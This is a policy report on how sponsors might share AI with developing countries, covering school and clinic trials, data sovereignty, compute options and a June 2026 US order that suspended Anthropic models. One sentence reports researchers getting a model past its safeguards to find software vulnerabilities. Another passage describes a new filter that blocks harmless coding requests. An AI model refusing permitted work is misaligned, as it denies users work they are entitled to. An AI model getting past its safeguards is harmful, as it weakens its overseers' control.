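The most encouraging trials are in schools. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school English programme at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. A lottery allocated places among first-year senior secondary students who volunteered. Those selected could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in mid-2024. Students worked in pairs, sharing a computer and using Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4. Teachers started each session with a prepared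 prompt that instructed the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked around keeping students on task.

Students who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who didn't, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. But the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the programme taught and ordinary lessons may not have. The gain in English alone was 0.23 standard deviations. More convincingly, the winners did 0.21 standard deviations better on their school's regular end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the programme had.

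De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. This figure is so high partly because students in many poorer countries learn little in a school year. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* cites a World Bank estimate that students in low- and middle-income countries progress by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in literacy per school year. On that scale, the gain in English alone would equal about 1.1 to 1.5 years. De Simone and colleagues also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of sessions, but this assumes that later sessions would help as much as the early ones, which seems unlikely.

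A sponsor can't tell from the trial how much the AI itself contributed, because winners got up to 18 extra hours of supervised English as well as a chatbot. Schools had to have computer labs to take part, and students with better grades gained more, as did those from better-off families. The programme helped students at every level, and girls caught up with boys, but it would not by itself narrow the gap between richer and poorer students.

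A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone partly deals with the problem of extra hours. In *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026), researchers asked maths teachers to use Gemini in half of their normal weekly lessons for eight weeks, so the AI took up existing lesson time. The trial covered 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 classrooms at 12 schools in Port Loko District (Ghahramani, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, 2026). Students in the AI classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be large or close to nothing. Google makes Gemini, so an independent trial would be more persuasive.

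Cheaper equipment may be enough. A study of 637 students in Ghana tested Rori, a maths tutor that works through WhatsApp. Researchers gave one group a phone for an hour a week to use Rori, while a comparison group had no access to it. After eight months, the Rori group had improved by 5.13 points on a 35-question test and the comparison group by 2.12, but a quarter of the students had dropped out. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a full-scale trial that researchers have since proposed.

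A trial in Türkiye suggests that programmes that simply hand out chatbots in poor countries could raise children's homework marks while reducing what they learn. Nearly a thousand secondary students practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints and guided them step by step, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. When the students later took a test without help, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version reduced this harm.

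### Field trials in business and farming

AI advice to small businesses has had equally uneven effects. Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*) randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to receive either a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. After five months, the mentor had made no difference to average performance. Businesses that were already doing well gained about 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while struggling ones did about 8 to 10% worse. Struggling owners may find it harder to tell which suggestions suit their business. A sponsor that looked only at the average would miss the harm to these owners.

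Farmers may need only a good forecast. The World Bank reports that an AI weather system in the Indian state of Telangana led some smallholders to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others made net savings of up to $560 each. Spending more and spending less can both make sense, since a farmer who expects good rain should plant more and one who expects drought should hold back. These figures are maximums, though, and a sponsor would want to know the average effect on income.

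### The clinics in Nairobi

The most thorough evidence from health care comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a supervised internship, see most patients there. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. Whenever an officer fills in an important field, GPT-4o checks the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before carrying on, but still makes the decision.

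Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who didn't, 39,849 in all. Independent doctors who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the difference in how patients felt later could easily be chance, with 3.8% of those in the AI group saying they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. The paper was written by staff of Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

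In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a more rigorous trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The uncertainty range was 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

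The officers' work did improve. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan as good when the officer had the tool. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped catch an infant's heart defect. The UN panel's report says Kenyan studies of this kind of tool "demonstrated improved outcomes", which is much more accurate for the quality of decisions than for patients' health.

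Several things may explain why better decisions didn't lead to clearly better health. About 98% of patients in both groups recovered without treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. In the red warnings that experts reviewed, officers fully followed the advice only about a fifth of the time, although the experts judged over 90% of it to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. An older system without AI had also already helped raise Penda's compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A weaker clinic might gain more from the tool, but would be less likely to have the records system it needs.

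AI Consult may still be worth paying for. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is that it prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The model would cost $40 for those 1,000 patients, or $8 per failure avoided. Spending on antibiotics also fell by $0.15 per patient, which is more than the model cost. A sponsor could sensibly fund a much larger trial before a national rollout. Detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

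### Will the market do it anyway?

Sceptics could accept all of this and still ask why anyone should pay to spread a technology that is already spreading fast without help. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. By one World Bank measure, the share of firms in developing countries that use AI has risen to match the share in the United States.

Cheap models cost little relative to average incomes, even in poor countries. The figures that Dennis and colleagues gave for early 2025 imply monthly GDP per person of about $106 in Ethiopia and $200 in India. At the list prices given earlier, and ignoring the charge for processing the questions, 1,000 answers a month of about 300 tokens each would cost $15 with Claude Fable 5. That is about 14% of average monthly income in Ethiopia and 7.5% in India. The same use of the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 would cost $1.32, or about 1.2%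 of average monthly income in Ethiopia and 0.7% in India. Many people earn far less than the average, but free chatbots cost nothing beyond the data and the phone.

The objection holds for general chatbots among people who are already online. It is much weaker for speakers of small languages and people with basic phones, whom companies have little reason to serve. Dennis and colleagues also point out that sharing can bring benefits sooner. A three-year delay in getting a working AI school tutor would last for half of a child's secondary education.

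The trials also suggest that sponsors can fund useful work that the market may not supply. The market mostly supplies general-purpose assistants, which left Turkish students worse at maths and struggling Kenyan entrepreneurs with lower earnings. The benefits often came from less profitable work around the model, such as writing careful prompts, training teachers and fitting the tool into a clinic's routine. Companies also have little reason to pay for a trial that might help their competitors or show that their product doesn't work. Public trials of existing tools may therefore be among the work least likely to happen without a development sponsor's money.

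### Advance market commitments

Sometimes a product that poor countries need doesn't exist because its buyers couldn't pay enough to cover its development. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to subsidise purchases of such a product if someone makes it. The sponsor sets out what the product must do, how much subsidy it will pay per unit and how many units it will subsidise. It pays nothing if no developer succeeds. In return for the subsidy, the developer agrees to keep selling the product at a low price after the subsidy ends.

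The best-known example is a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Donors committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines for low-income countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that companies developed three vaccines, more than 150 million children received them, and the programme saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Because the companies were already well on the way to a suitable vaccine, the case is better evidence that a commitment can expand supply and speed up delivery than that it can prompt invention.

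In a commitment for AI, a foundation might promise $4 for each of the first 5 million pupils who use an AI maths tutor that speaks Hausa and runs offline on a cheap phone. The tutor must first raise test scores by an agreed amount in an independent trial. Education ministries choose whether to buy it and pay $0.50 per pupil, which discourages them from ordering something they won't use. The foundation pays at most $20 million, and the developer bears the risk of failure.

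AI changes faster than vaccines, which makes the contract harder to write. By the time a developer finishes the tutor, a free general-purpose model may do the same job. The foundation could guard against this by paying only for improvement over the best free product at the time of the trial, but that would put more risk on the developer and might deter small local firms. The foundation would also need to keep the final test secret, because a developer could otherwise train its product to pass it. An ordinary grant is probably better when nobody can yet specify what a good product would look like.

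The promise must also be credible, because a developer won't spend years on a product if the sponsor can cancel. A pledge "subject to the availability of funds", like the State Department's in 2024, would not be enough. The sponsor could instead put the money in a separate account at the start.

### What the UN has built and what it lacks

The UN's work on AI for development grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted at the 2024 Summit of the Future. The compact led to two new bodies, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, Onmanorama (2026) reported, and the panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Governments discussed the findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The second will be in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Canadian AI institute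 whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, co-chairs the panel.

The Dialogue gives poorer countries a place in discussions that have mostly taken place without them. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major talks on AI governance. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting. Its proposed themes included access to AI applications, high-performance computing for developing countries and open-source models, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A development programme would need recipients' views on these subjects.

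Neither body can pay for such a programme. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue is a place for governments and others to talk. The compact also asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways of financing AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. The Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI, but in July 2026 the panel still described it as a proposal that "may help". The UN has no frontier models or large stock of chips to give away, so it depends on governments and companies that have them.

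An AI fund would face difficult politics. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network finds that the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI computing power, now opposes the sustainable development agenda. Since aid budgets are shrinking, donors might also pay for the fund by cutting aid for vaccines or school meals. Even a well-run fund could then leave poor people worse off, so its founders should ask for money on top of existing aid and check each year whether donors' other contributions have fallen.

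## Designing for self-determination

A sponsor whose motive is self-determination has to ask what the recipient could still do if the sponsor left. A free AI service that only a foreign company can repair, adapt or continue may improve many lives and still fail this test. Recipient governments often claim a right to more control, and international law partly supports that claim.

### What UN law promises

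The UN Charter of 1945 makes respect for the self-determination of peoples a basis of friendly relations between countries. In Articles 55 and 56, members also pledge to act together and separately for economic and social progress. The Charter doesn't define "a people" or specify what one state owes another.

Self-determination became a treaty right through two human rights covenants of 1966 with the same first article. Under one of them, the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), all peoples may "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development" and dispose of their own natural wealth. *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right* points out that peoples freely "determine" their political status but only "pursue" their development. The clause on natural wealth protects what a people already has, so it would cover lithium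 under Bolivian soil but would not give Bolivia a claim to AI chips in Virginia.

Two other articles of the economic covenant are more relevant to technology. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and Article 2 commits each state to take steps through "international assistance and co-operation, especially economic and technical". A government could cite both when asking for help with AI. However, the covenant doesn't specify how much help is due, which technologies it covers or which state must help which. Article 15 also protects the interests of authors and inventors, so it leaves open how far others may use their work for free. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so it is not bound by it.

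The strongest language is in the Declaration on the Right to Development, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1986. It makes development a right of "every human person and all peoples", gives states a duty to cooperate, and describes international cooperation as essential for providing developing countries with "appropriate means and facilities", a phrase that could easily include compute. But the declaration is not legally binding. The United States voted against it, and eight countries abstained, including Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany. Subedi writes in *Declaration on the Right to Development*, a note for the UN's legal library, that the text doesn't clearly specify anyone's obligations. It can be read as giving rights to states as well as to individuals and peoples. A government could therefore use it to claim help from abroad, and its citizens could use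 it to claim a share of that help.

The United Nations (2007) applied the principle to Indigenous peoples in a further declaration, which 143 countries supported. It recognises their right to self-determination, to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and to access financial and technical assistance. The declaration is not binding as a treaty is, and the right to assistance does not specify who must provide which technology.

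These texts describe development as something that peoples direct for themselves. None of them plainly obliges a state to share AI, but they are relevant to how a willing sponsor should do so. A programme in which foreigners choose the tools, the users and the rules would be hard to reconcile with this view of development, even if it raised incomes.

### When a state and a people both claim control

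A government that demands control over foreign technology may refuse the same control to a people within its borders. First Nations in Canada claim control over their own data through the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a community collectively owns information about itself and controls how others collect and use it. Its members can see the information wherever it is held, and the community keeps physical possession, which makes the other three principles easier to enforce. In New Zealand, the Te Mana Raraunga network campaigns for Māori data sovereignty on similar grounds. Dennis and colleagues mention both in a footnote to a definition that is otherwise about nations, and most AI policy gives them similarly little attention.

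The two kinds of claim can conflict even when no foreigner is involved. Suppose a sponsor pays for a speech-recognition model in an Indigenous language, and the national health ministry stores the recordings in a state data centre. No foreign company can access them, so the ministry has the sovereignty it wanted, but the community that made the recordings may have none. It can't stop the ministry from licensing them to an advertiser, and it may have to apply for a copy of its own elders' stories. If the community held the recordings and licensed them only for a health helpline, patients would get the same service and the community would control how the recordings were used.

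A sponsor can make the community a party to the agreement, with its own right to refuse. Consent has to come before training, because returning the recordings afterwards won't undo what the model has learned from them. The agreement should also cover the model. This approach takes time, and several bodies may claim to speak for one people. It also needs the government's cooperation, which sponsors can't take for granted. Canada and New Zealand were two of the four countries that voted against the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, although both later endorsed it.

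### How dependence builds up

Dependence usually grows through a series of sensible decisions. For example, a tax office adopts a foreign AI service because it is the best available. Staff learn to use it, programmers connect it to the office's records, and the old software contract lapses because nobody needs it. Each step saves money but makes it more expensive to stop using the service.

The tax office then depends on decisions made by others. The supplier can raise the price or change how the model behaves, the cloud company hosting the model can suspend the account, and the supplier's government can order either company to end the service. Dennis and colleagues warn that a recipient may be worse off after losing a service this way than if it had never had it, because it planned around the service and gave up its alternatives.

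### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the company received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign staff. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

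According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

The product was slightly different when users got it back. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter, trained in close cooperation with the government, that blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and passes them to an older model. After 7 July, subscribers on most plans also had to use credits to keep using Fable 5, though the company may have intended that anyway. Within a month, users abroad had seen others switch off a model, change its behaviour and set new payment terms. The government was responsible for the shutdown, the company for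 the payment terms, and both contributed to the filter.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, says that weaker models, including an open Chinese one, could find the same flaws. A recipient doesn't need to settle the dispute, because a hospital loses the service for just as long whether the government's reasons are good or bad.

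*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains why ordinary planning for supplier failure would not have helped. The order took effect faster than any government could buy a replacement. Customers who reached the models through other cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on the developer. Their contracts usually offered no remedy. Governments can also restore access selectively. Mythos 5 returned first to approved American organisations, while foreign partners waited. This control lets a government ask for something in return for restoring access.

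The episode is weaker evidence about most existing sharing programmes. Anthropic's other models kept running throughout, and the tools in the Nigerian and Kenyan trials used models well behind the frontier. American customers lost access as well, so the order was not aimed at poor countries, and it lasted less than three weeks. The risk is greatest for countries that need the best models, for example to find flaws in their own networks before attackers do. Restrictions on those models may continue. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

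A recipient can think of a local fallback as insurance against sudden withdrawal. Suppose a withdrawal would cost a country $20 million in disrupted services, and a fallback costing $1 million a year would prevent three-quarters of that loss. The fallback would save $15 million per withdrawal, so it pays for itself if the chance of one is above about 7% a year. Nobody can estimate that chance well from a single case, but many fallbacks will be worth buying for a tax system or an emergency line but not for a homework app.

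Satellite navigation is a useful precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of being denied access was enough on its own to lead Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Most countries didn't build a system, but they also became less dependent on GPS because an ordinary phone can now use several systems at once. A small country may benefit more from being able to change supplier than from having its own system.

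### A design that survives the sponsor's departure

A programme for self-determination should leave the recipient able to carry on if the sponsor withdraws, prices rise or the model changes in a way the recipient doesn't want. The recipient should first have legal title to the chips, the software licences and any model the programme trains, so that the sponsor can't easily take them back. The sponsor should also pay for electricity, repairs and replacement during the first years, because a country that can't afford to run the hardware will soon have to ask someone else to run it.

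Local staff must also be able to operate the equipment and judge whether a model is any good. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national capacity to test models and train specialists costs tens of millions of dollars a year. Trained engineers may emigrate, so the budget should include salaries that give them a reason to stay. A simple test is whether local staff have restored the whole system from backups without the supplier's help.

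A promise of "local storage" isn't enough to protect a country's data. According to AII's *Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026), buyers who ask for "sovereign" compute may mean that they hold the encryption keys, that the site has no internet connection, or that foreign courts have no jurisdiction over it. These are different products at different prices. For instance, an American company that stores a ministry's files in Nairobi may still have to hand them over under a valid American court order, unless only the ministry can decrypt them.

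A recipient's right to leave matters as much as what it owns. Dennis and colleagues give two examples of terms that would undermine independence: a ban on developing competing models and a requirement to use only the sponsor's cloud. A better agreement lets the recipient take its data and adapted models away in standard formats, and gives at least as much notice as a move would take. No company can promise to disobey its own government, as events in June 2026 showed, but it can put money for the move into a separate account at the start, and let the recipient draw on it if access ends for any reason.

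Finally, recipients need a vote on who gets what. If votes are weighted by contribution, the sponsor that controls the supply also controls the allocation. A shared compute fund could instead require majorities of both sponsors and recipients to approve each round of allocations, with separate seats for Indigenous peoples whose data it uses. Sponsors would give up some control over quality and might contribute less. A sponsor that finds this unacceptable probably has a motive other than supporting recipients' self-determination.

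### Ways to supply compute and models

Few countries could do without foreign suppliers, and most don't try. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies that help a country make independent decisions, short of self-sufficiency. The options below differ mainly in who can stop the service. The rough cost estimates for owned compute and adapted models come from Woodward and Rogoyski.

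| Option | Who can stop it | Cost to the recipient | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud capacity | The provider or its government, within days | Low at first, then a charge for each hour of use | Nearly anything, including the best closed models |
| Foreign-owned data centre in the country | The owner or its government, though the host state has some legal hold over the site | Often land, power and tax breaks | Whatever the owner permits, with less delay for local users |
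| Nationally owned compute | Nobody abroad can easily stop installed chips, but suppliers can refuse new ones | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and essential services | Open-weight and licensed models |
| Open-weight models | Nobody, once the recipient has a copy | Free to download; a few million dollars to adapt to a national language | Most tasks, usually some months behind the best closed models |

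Renting computing capacity makes sense for experiments and for services that can tolerate an interruption, but in much of the world it means using data centres abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in 39 countries, only 30 of which had regions offering the graphics processors that AI uses. China and the United States together had 49 regions with such processors, nearly as many as all other countries combined.

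Hosting a foreign-owned data centre often gives a country little independence. Leicht, in *The Future of AI Export Deals*, accepts that the "sovereign" compute OpenAI sells abroad is more sovereign than a ChatGPT subscription, but doubts that it frees buyers from foreign leverage. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% had a foreign partner, usually an American one. They report its conclusion that national data centres meant to end dependence on American cloud providers mostly shift it to another layer of the technology stack. The United Arab Emirates, which has reportedly put $148 billion into AI since early 2024, still relies on American chips and accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

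National ownership gives more protection, but that protection declines as the chips age. Besides the Taiwanese foundry that makes most advanced chips, new supplies depend on Nvidia, which has an estimated 88% of the market for AI processors, and on one Dutch firm, ASML, which supplies the most advanced chip-making machines, according to TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy*. A country that falls out with the United States could keep using its installed chips for some years but would struggle to replace them.

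How much compute a country needs depends on what it wants to do. Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* distinguishes between running models, training specialised ones and training at the frontier. Older chips are often good enough to run models, so a sponsor could help a lot with hardware that its own companies no longer want. A specialised training run may be better served by a small number of new chips. Frontier training is out of reach for nearly everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. They also note that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. A determined country can therefore always build a model that matches an older one, but someone else will usually have published a better one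 by then.

### Open-weight models as a shared benefit

Open-weight models come closest to a gift the giver can't take back. A recipient can adapt its copy to local languages, keep the same version for as long as it likes and run it on data it would never send abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Sharing with one more country costs the developer almost nothing, though China also has its own reasons for promoting its open models.

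The reaction to the June order showed how attractive this has become. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after Anthropic's shutdown and advertised it as free of borders. The day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, based on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to American policy, but training a large model takes longer than a day, so the order can have influenced only their timing and marketing. Still, the fact that a city government had a model ready to publish is a sign of the appeal.

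A downloaded model needs chips to run on. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model fills 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading Kimi K3 takes at least 35 of them, which cost roughly a million dollars. A government can afford that, but a village school would have to use a much smaller model or connect to one that the government runs. The 10,000 chips in the gift imagined earlier could hold about 285 copies of Kimi K3.

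The difference in capability also depends on the task. British and American government testers put Kimi K3 through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, while the leading American models, with their safeguards off, reached step 28.5. A health ministry that wants to summarise patient notes would hardly notice such a gap, but a national cyber-defence agency may have good reason to keep paying for closed models as well.

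CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that no country can suddenly ban the use of open models. That is right about copies people already have, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could stop its companies from publishing future models. They add that in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese models. A group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the US government to object. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store the weights they can legally hold and keep the hardware to run them, instead of relying on a download site.

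This suggests a fairly cheap programme, in which a sponsor could pay for a national or regional archive of open models, a modest cluster to run them, and staff to test each new release before ministries adopt it. Recipients would still depend on foreign developers for better models, but not for the ones they already use. The sponsor would have to accept that users can remove a model's safeguards and that nobody can recall a released model.

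### What the World Bank's trade model implies

Some governments hope that data centres will pay for themselves through exports. Lokshin's trade model for the World Bank is the most careful test of that hope. It estimates that production costs differ by 12 to 20% between countries. The model is Ricardian, so it assumes that countries export what they can produce relatively cheaply. The price to a foreign buyer starts with the cost of production. Distance raises that price when the buyer needs quick answers, but not for training. The model also adds a "sovereignty premium" for buyers who distrust the seller's country. Lokshin corrects electricity prices for subsidies, which would otherwise make some producers look cheaper than they are.

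Hardware makes up about 90% of the unit cost, so cheap electricity can reduce it only a little. If a country produces an hour of compute for $0.85 and a rich country does so for $1, a premium of 18% is enough to cancel the difference. In the model, rich-country buyers' distrust eliminates nearly all of developing countries' exports. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer, but it has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in the sector. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters imply that 10,000 chips would need 13 to 18 megawatts, around three times that capacity.

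Borrowing costs put local operators at a bigger disadvantage than electricity costs do. A local operator that pays 10 percentage points more for its capital than a large Western cloud company spends an extra $0.29 for each hour it uses a processor, about four times the spread in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. For 10,000 processors running all year, that comes to about $25 million. A sponsor could therefore do a lot for national ownership by offering cheap loans or guarantees, and this might achieve more than giving away a smaller number of chips.

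Delay is also expensive. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the facility's lifetime. The sum would differ in a poorer country, but chips there also lose value while a data centre has no grid connection, so a sponsor should arrange the power supply first.

Lokshin's results are more discouraging for countries that want to sell compute than for those that only want to use their own. If production costs differ by at most a fifth across countries, a country doesn't give up much by computing at home. Lokshin, in *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), even calls compute the easiest tradable sector to enter on cost grounds. The model treats distrust of foreign compute as a cost, which it is for trade, but after June 2026 a government might reasonably see that distrust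 as prudent and the premium for domestic compute as insurance.

The main danger for a national data centre is low use. Suppose hardware is 90% of the cost at full use and has to be paid for regardless, while the other 10% varies with use. Each useful hour then costs 1.9 times as much at half capacity as at full capacity, and 3.7 times as much at a quarter. Many small countries would struggle to keep a large cluster busy. They could share one with their neighbours, though the others would then depend a little on the host country.

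### The fiscal objection and the replies to it

Many governments can't afford even a sensible data centre. *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian's November 2026 article for the Center for Global Development, argues for spending less. Public debt is already high in much of the developing world, and governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. Tax breaks, cheap power and loan guarantees may not appear in the budget until something goes wrong. Grigorian recommends that governments concentrate on adopting AI, by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use the technology.

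Rules that exclude foreign suppliers can have drawbacks too. In a study reported by Computer Weekly, a consultancy criticised South Korea for security rules that effectively kept foreign cloud companies out of public-sector work. The consultancy preferred Singapore's approach of applying strict controls where the risks are highest and using global providers for the rest.

Supporters of domestic capacity reply that sovereignty often means something more modest than building a national rival to OpenAI. The term now appears in AI policies from the European Union to India, Singapore and Africa, as Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) observe. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy makes building capabilities one of five priorities, alongside using AI's benefits, limiting its risks, attracting investment and cooperating. Supporters also argue that adoption depends on capacity, because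 a ministry with no engineers can't tell a good product from a bad one or negotiate its price, and engineers learn by running real systems.

India's government has responded partly by supporting models such as Sarvam, which are trained for use in health and education in Indian languages that the market neglects. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, also subsidises computing time for start-ups and researchers on chips that private providers operate in India. Because the government pays for use, taxpayers bear less of the risk of idle hardware. India has gained control over what its models do, but it still depends on foreign chips and capital.

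Latin American countries are pursuing self-determination in AI through both national spending and shared projects. Brazil's plan for 2024 to 2028 sets aside about R$23 billion (roughly $4 billion) for AI, including a supercomputer and models in Portuguese. Few of its neighbours could spend as much. Chile's national AI centre instead leads Latam-GPT, an open language model that institutions across the region are developing together. Sharing the work spreads the cost and gives smaller countries some say over a model that none of them could justify building alone.

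These replies are convincing for skills, language data, model testing and enough compute to keep essential services going, but much weaker for large data centres whose backers count on foreign customers. *Sovereign AI (2025)*, which models the choices of countries such as India, gives another reason for balance. It treats sovereignty as a function of data, compute, control over models and norms, and finds that a country can hardly control its models if either its data or its compute lags behind. A finance minister with $50 million might therefore do better to fund a small cluster, a language archive and 100 well-paid engineers than to spend it all on a data centre.

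## Designing to win partner countries

A sponsor's aims can include the dependence that recipient governments try to avoid. A frontier AI state may offer AI to countries without a frontier industry in return for market share, common technical standards, diplomatic support or help in limiting a rival. Each aim calls for different partners. A sponsor that wants customers needs countries with money or fast-growing demand. One that wants support at the United Nations can find it in small, poor states, since every member has one vote in the General Assembly. A sponsor trying to keep chips from a rival needs help from countries that smugglers use, whatever their size or politics.

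### A coalition that trades AI for support

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an ambitious version of this bargain in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain for advanced AI and slow its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". As the coalition grew, its adversaries would have fewer allies, and Amodei hoped they would eventually prefer to stop competing and accept the same bargain. The essay compares the offer with Atoms for Peace.

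A sponsor can ask for more from a partner country the further its offer exceeds the country's best alternative. Suppose an American package is worth $100 million a year to a country and a Chinese one $80 million. The country would accept political demands that cost it up to $20 million a year, however much the package cost to supply. Once the country has built its services around the American package, leaving might cost another $50 million, and the sponsor could ask for more. Sponsors seeking influence therefore like services that are hard to leave.

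By this measure, American bargaining power at the end of 2026 comes more from hardware than from models. The best open models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a country that turned down an American model would lose little in everyday use. Chips are harder to replace, because the United States has most of the world's AI compute and Huawei produces far less than Nvidia. A coalition that followed Amodei's plan would probably win more support by offering compute than models.

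The coalition would also have to decide how strictly to insist on democracy. A strict rule would exclude some of the countries with the most money and energy for data centres. The American government hasn't applied one. In November 2026, it agreed to let Qatar, a monarchy, import "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

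### The American AI Exports Program

The US government promotes the country's AI abroad mainly through a sales programme, the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump set up through Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025. The order, published as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. It also presents the worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models as a way to strengthen relations with allies. Reducing poverty is not among its aims, although its examples of useful applications include health care, education and agriculture.

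Companies take part by forming a consortium that can offer a "full-stack" package, meaning everything a customer needs to run AI. The call for proposals, in the Federal Register (2026), required five layers:

1. Chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking.
2. Systems for preparing and labelling data.
3. AI models.
4. Security for those models.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as farming, teaching, finance or defence.

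For example, one consortium might rent computing capacity to a health ministry, organise its patient records, and supply a language model, cybersecurity and a tool that drafts doctors' notes. The ministry could also buy only some of these layers.

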